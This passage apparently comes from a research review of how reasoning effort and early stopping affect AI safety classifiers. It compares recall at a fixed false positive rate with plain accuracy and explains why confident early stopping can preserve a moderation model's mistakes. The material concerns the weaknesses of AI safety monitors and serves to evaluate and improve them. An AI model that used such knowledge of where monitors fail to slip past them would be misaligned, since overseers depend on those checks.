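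The advice leaves the choice of measure to the user. For a classifier, thinking can raise accuracy while lowering recall at 1% FPR, so a sweep that measures accuracy could favour the wrong setting. An operator with a strict FPR limit should set a separate threshold at each effort level to meet that limit, then compare recall.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues compares its own tests with 15 earlier studies. They cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and factuality, and they measure accuracy, not recall within an FPR limit. The reranking study is closer to classification, but its model ranks each list of documents without producing scores that could be used to set a threshold. The closest evidence on safety classifiers is the effort comparison by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, in which high effort lowered F1.

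Early stopping may improve accuracy without improving recall. Stopping a moderation model early might preserve recall only because more false alarms go uncorrected. Whether it improves recall at the same false positive rate depends on how well the model's scores rank violating messages above benign ones.

Some stopping rules could even make the ranking problem worse. A rule that waits until the model is confident stops when the score is already close to 0 or 1. If the model is confidently wrong about a harmless message, the rule ends the chain before the model can correct the mistake. Stopping before the model states a verdict might leave more of its doubt in the score, but the answer would have less reasoning behind it. Modestly shortening the chains may not help either, because the chains that distorted the scores in *The Cost of Reasoning* were already short.
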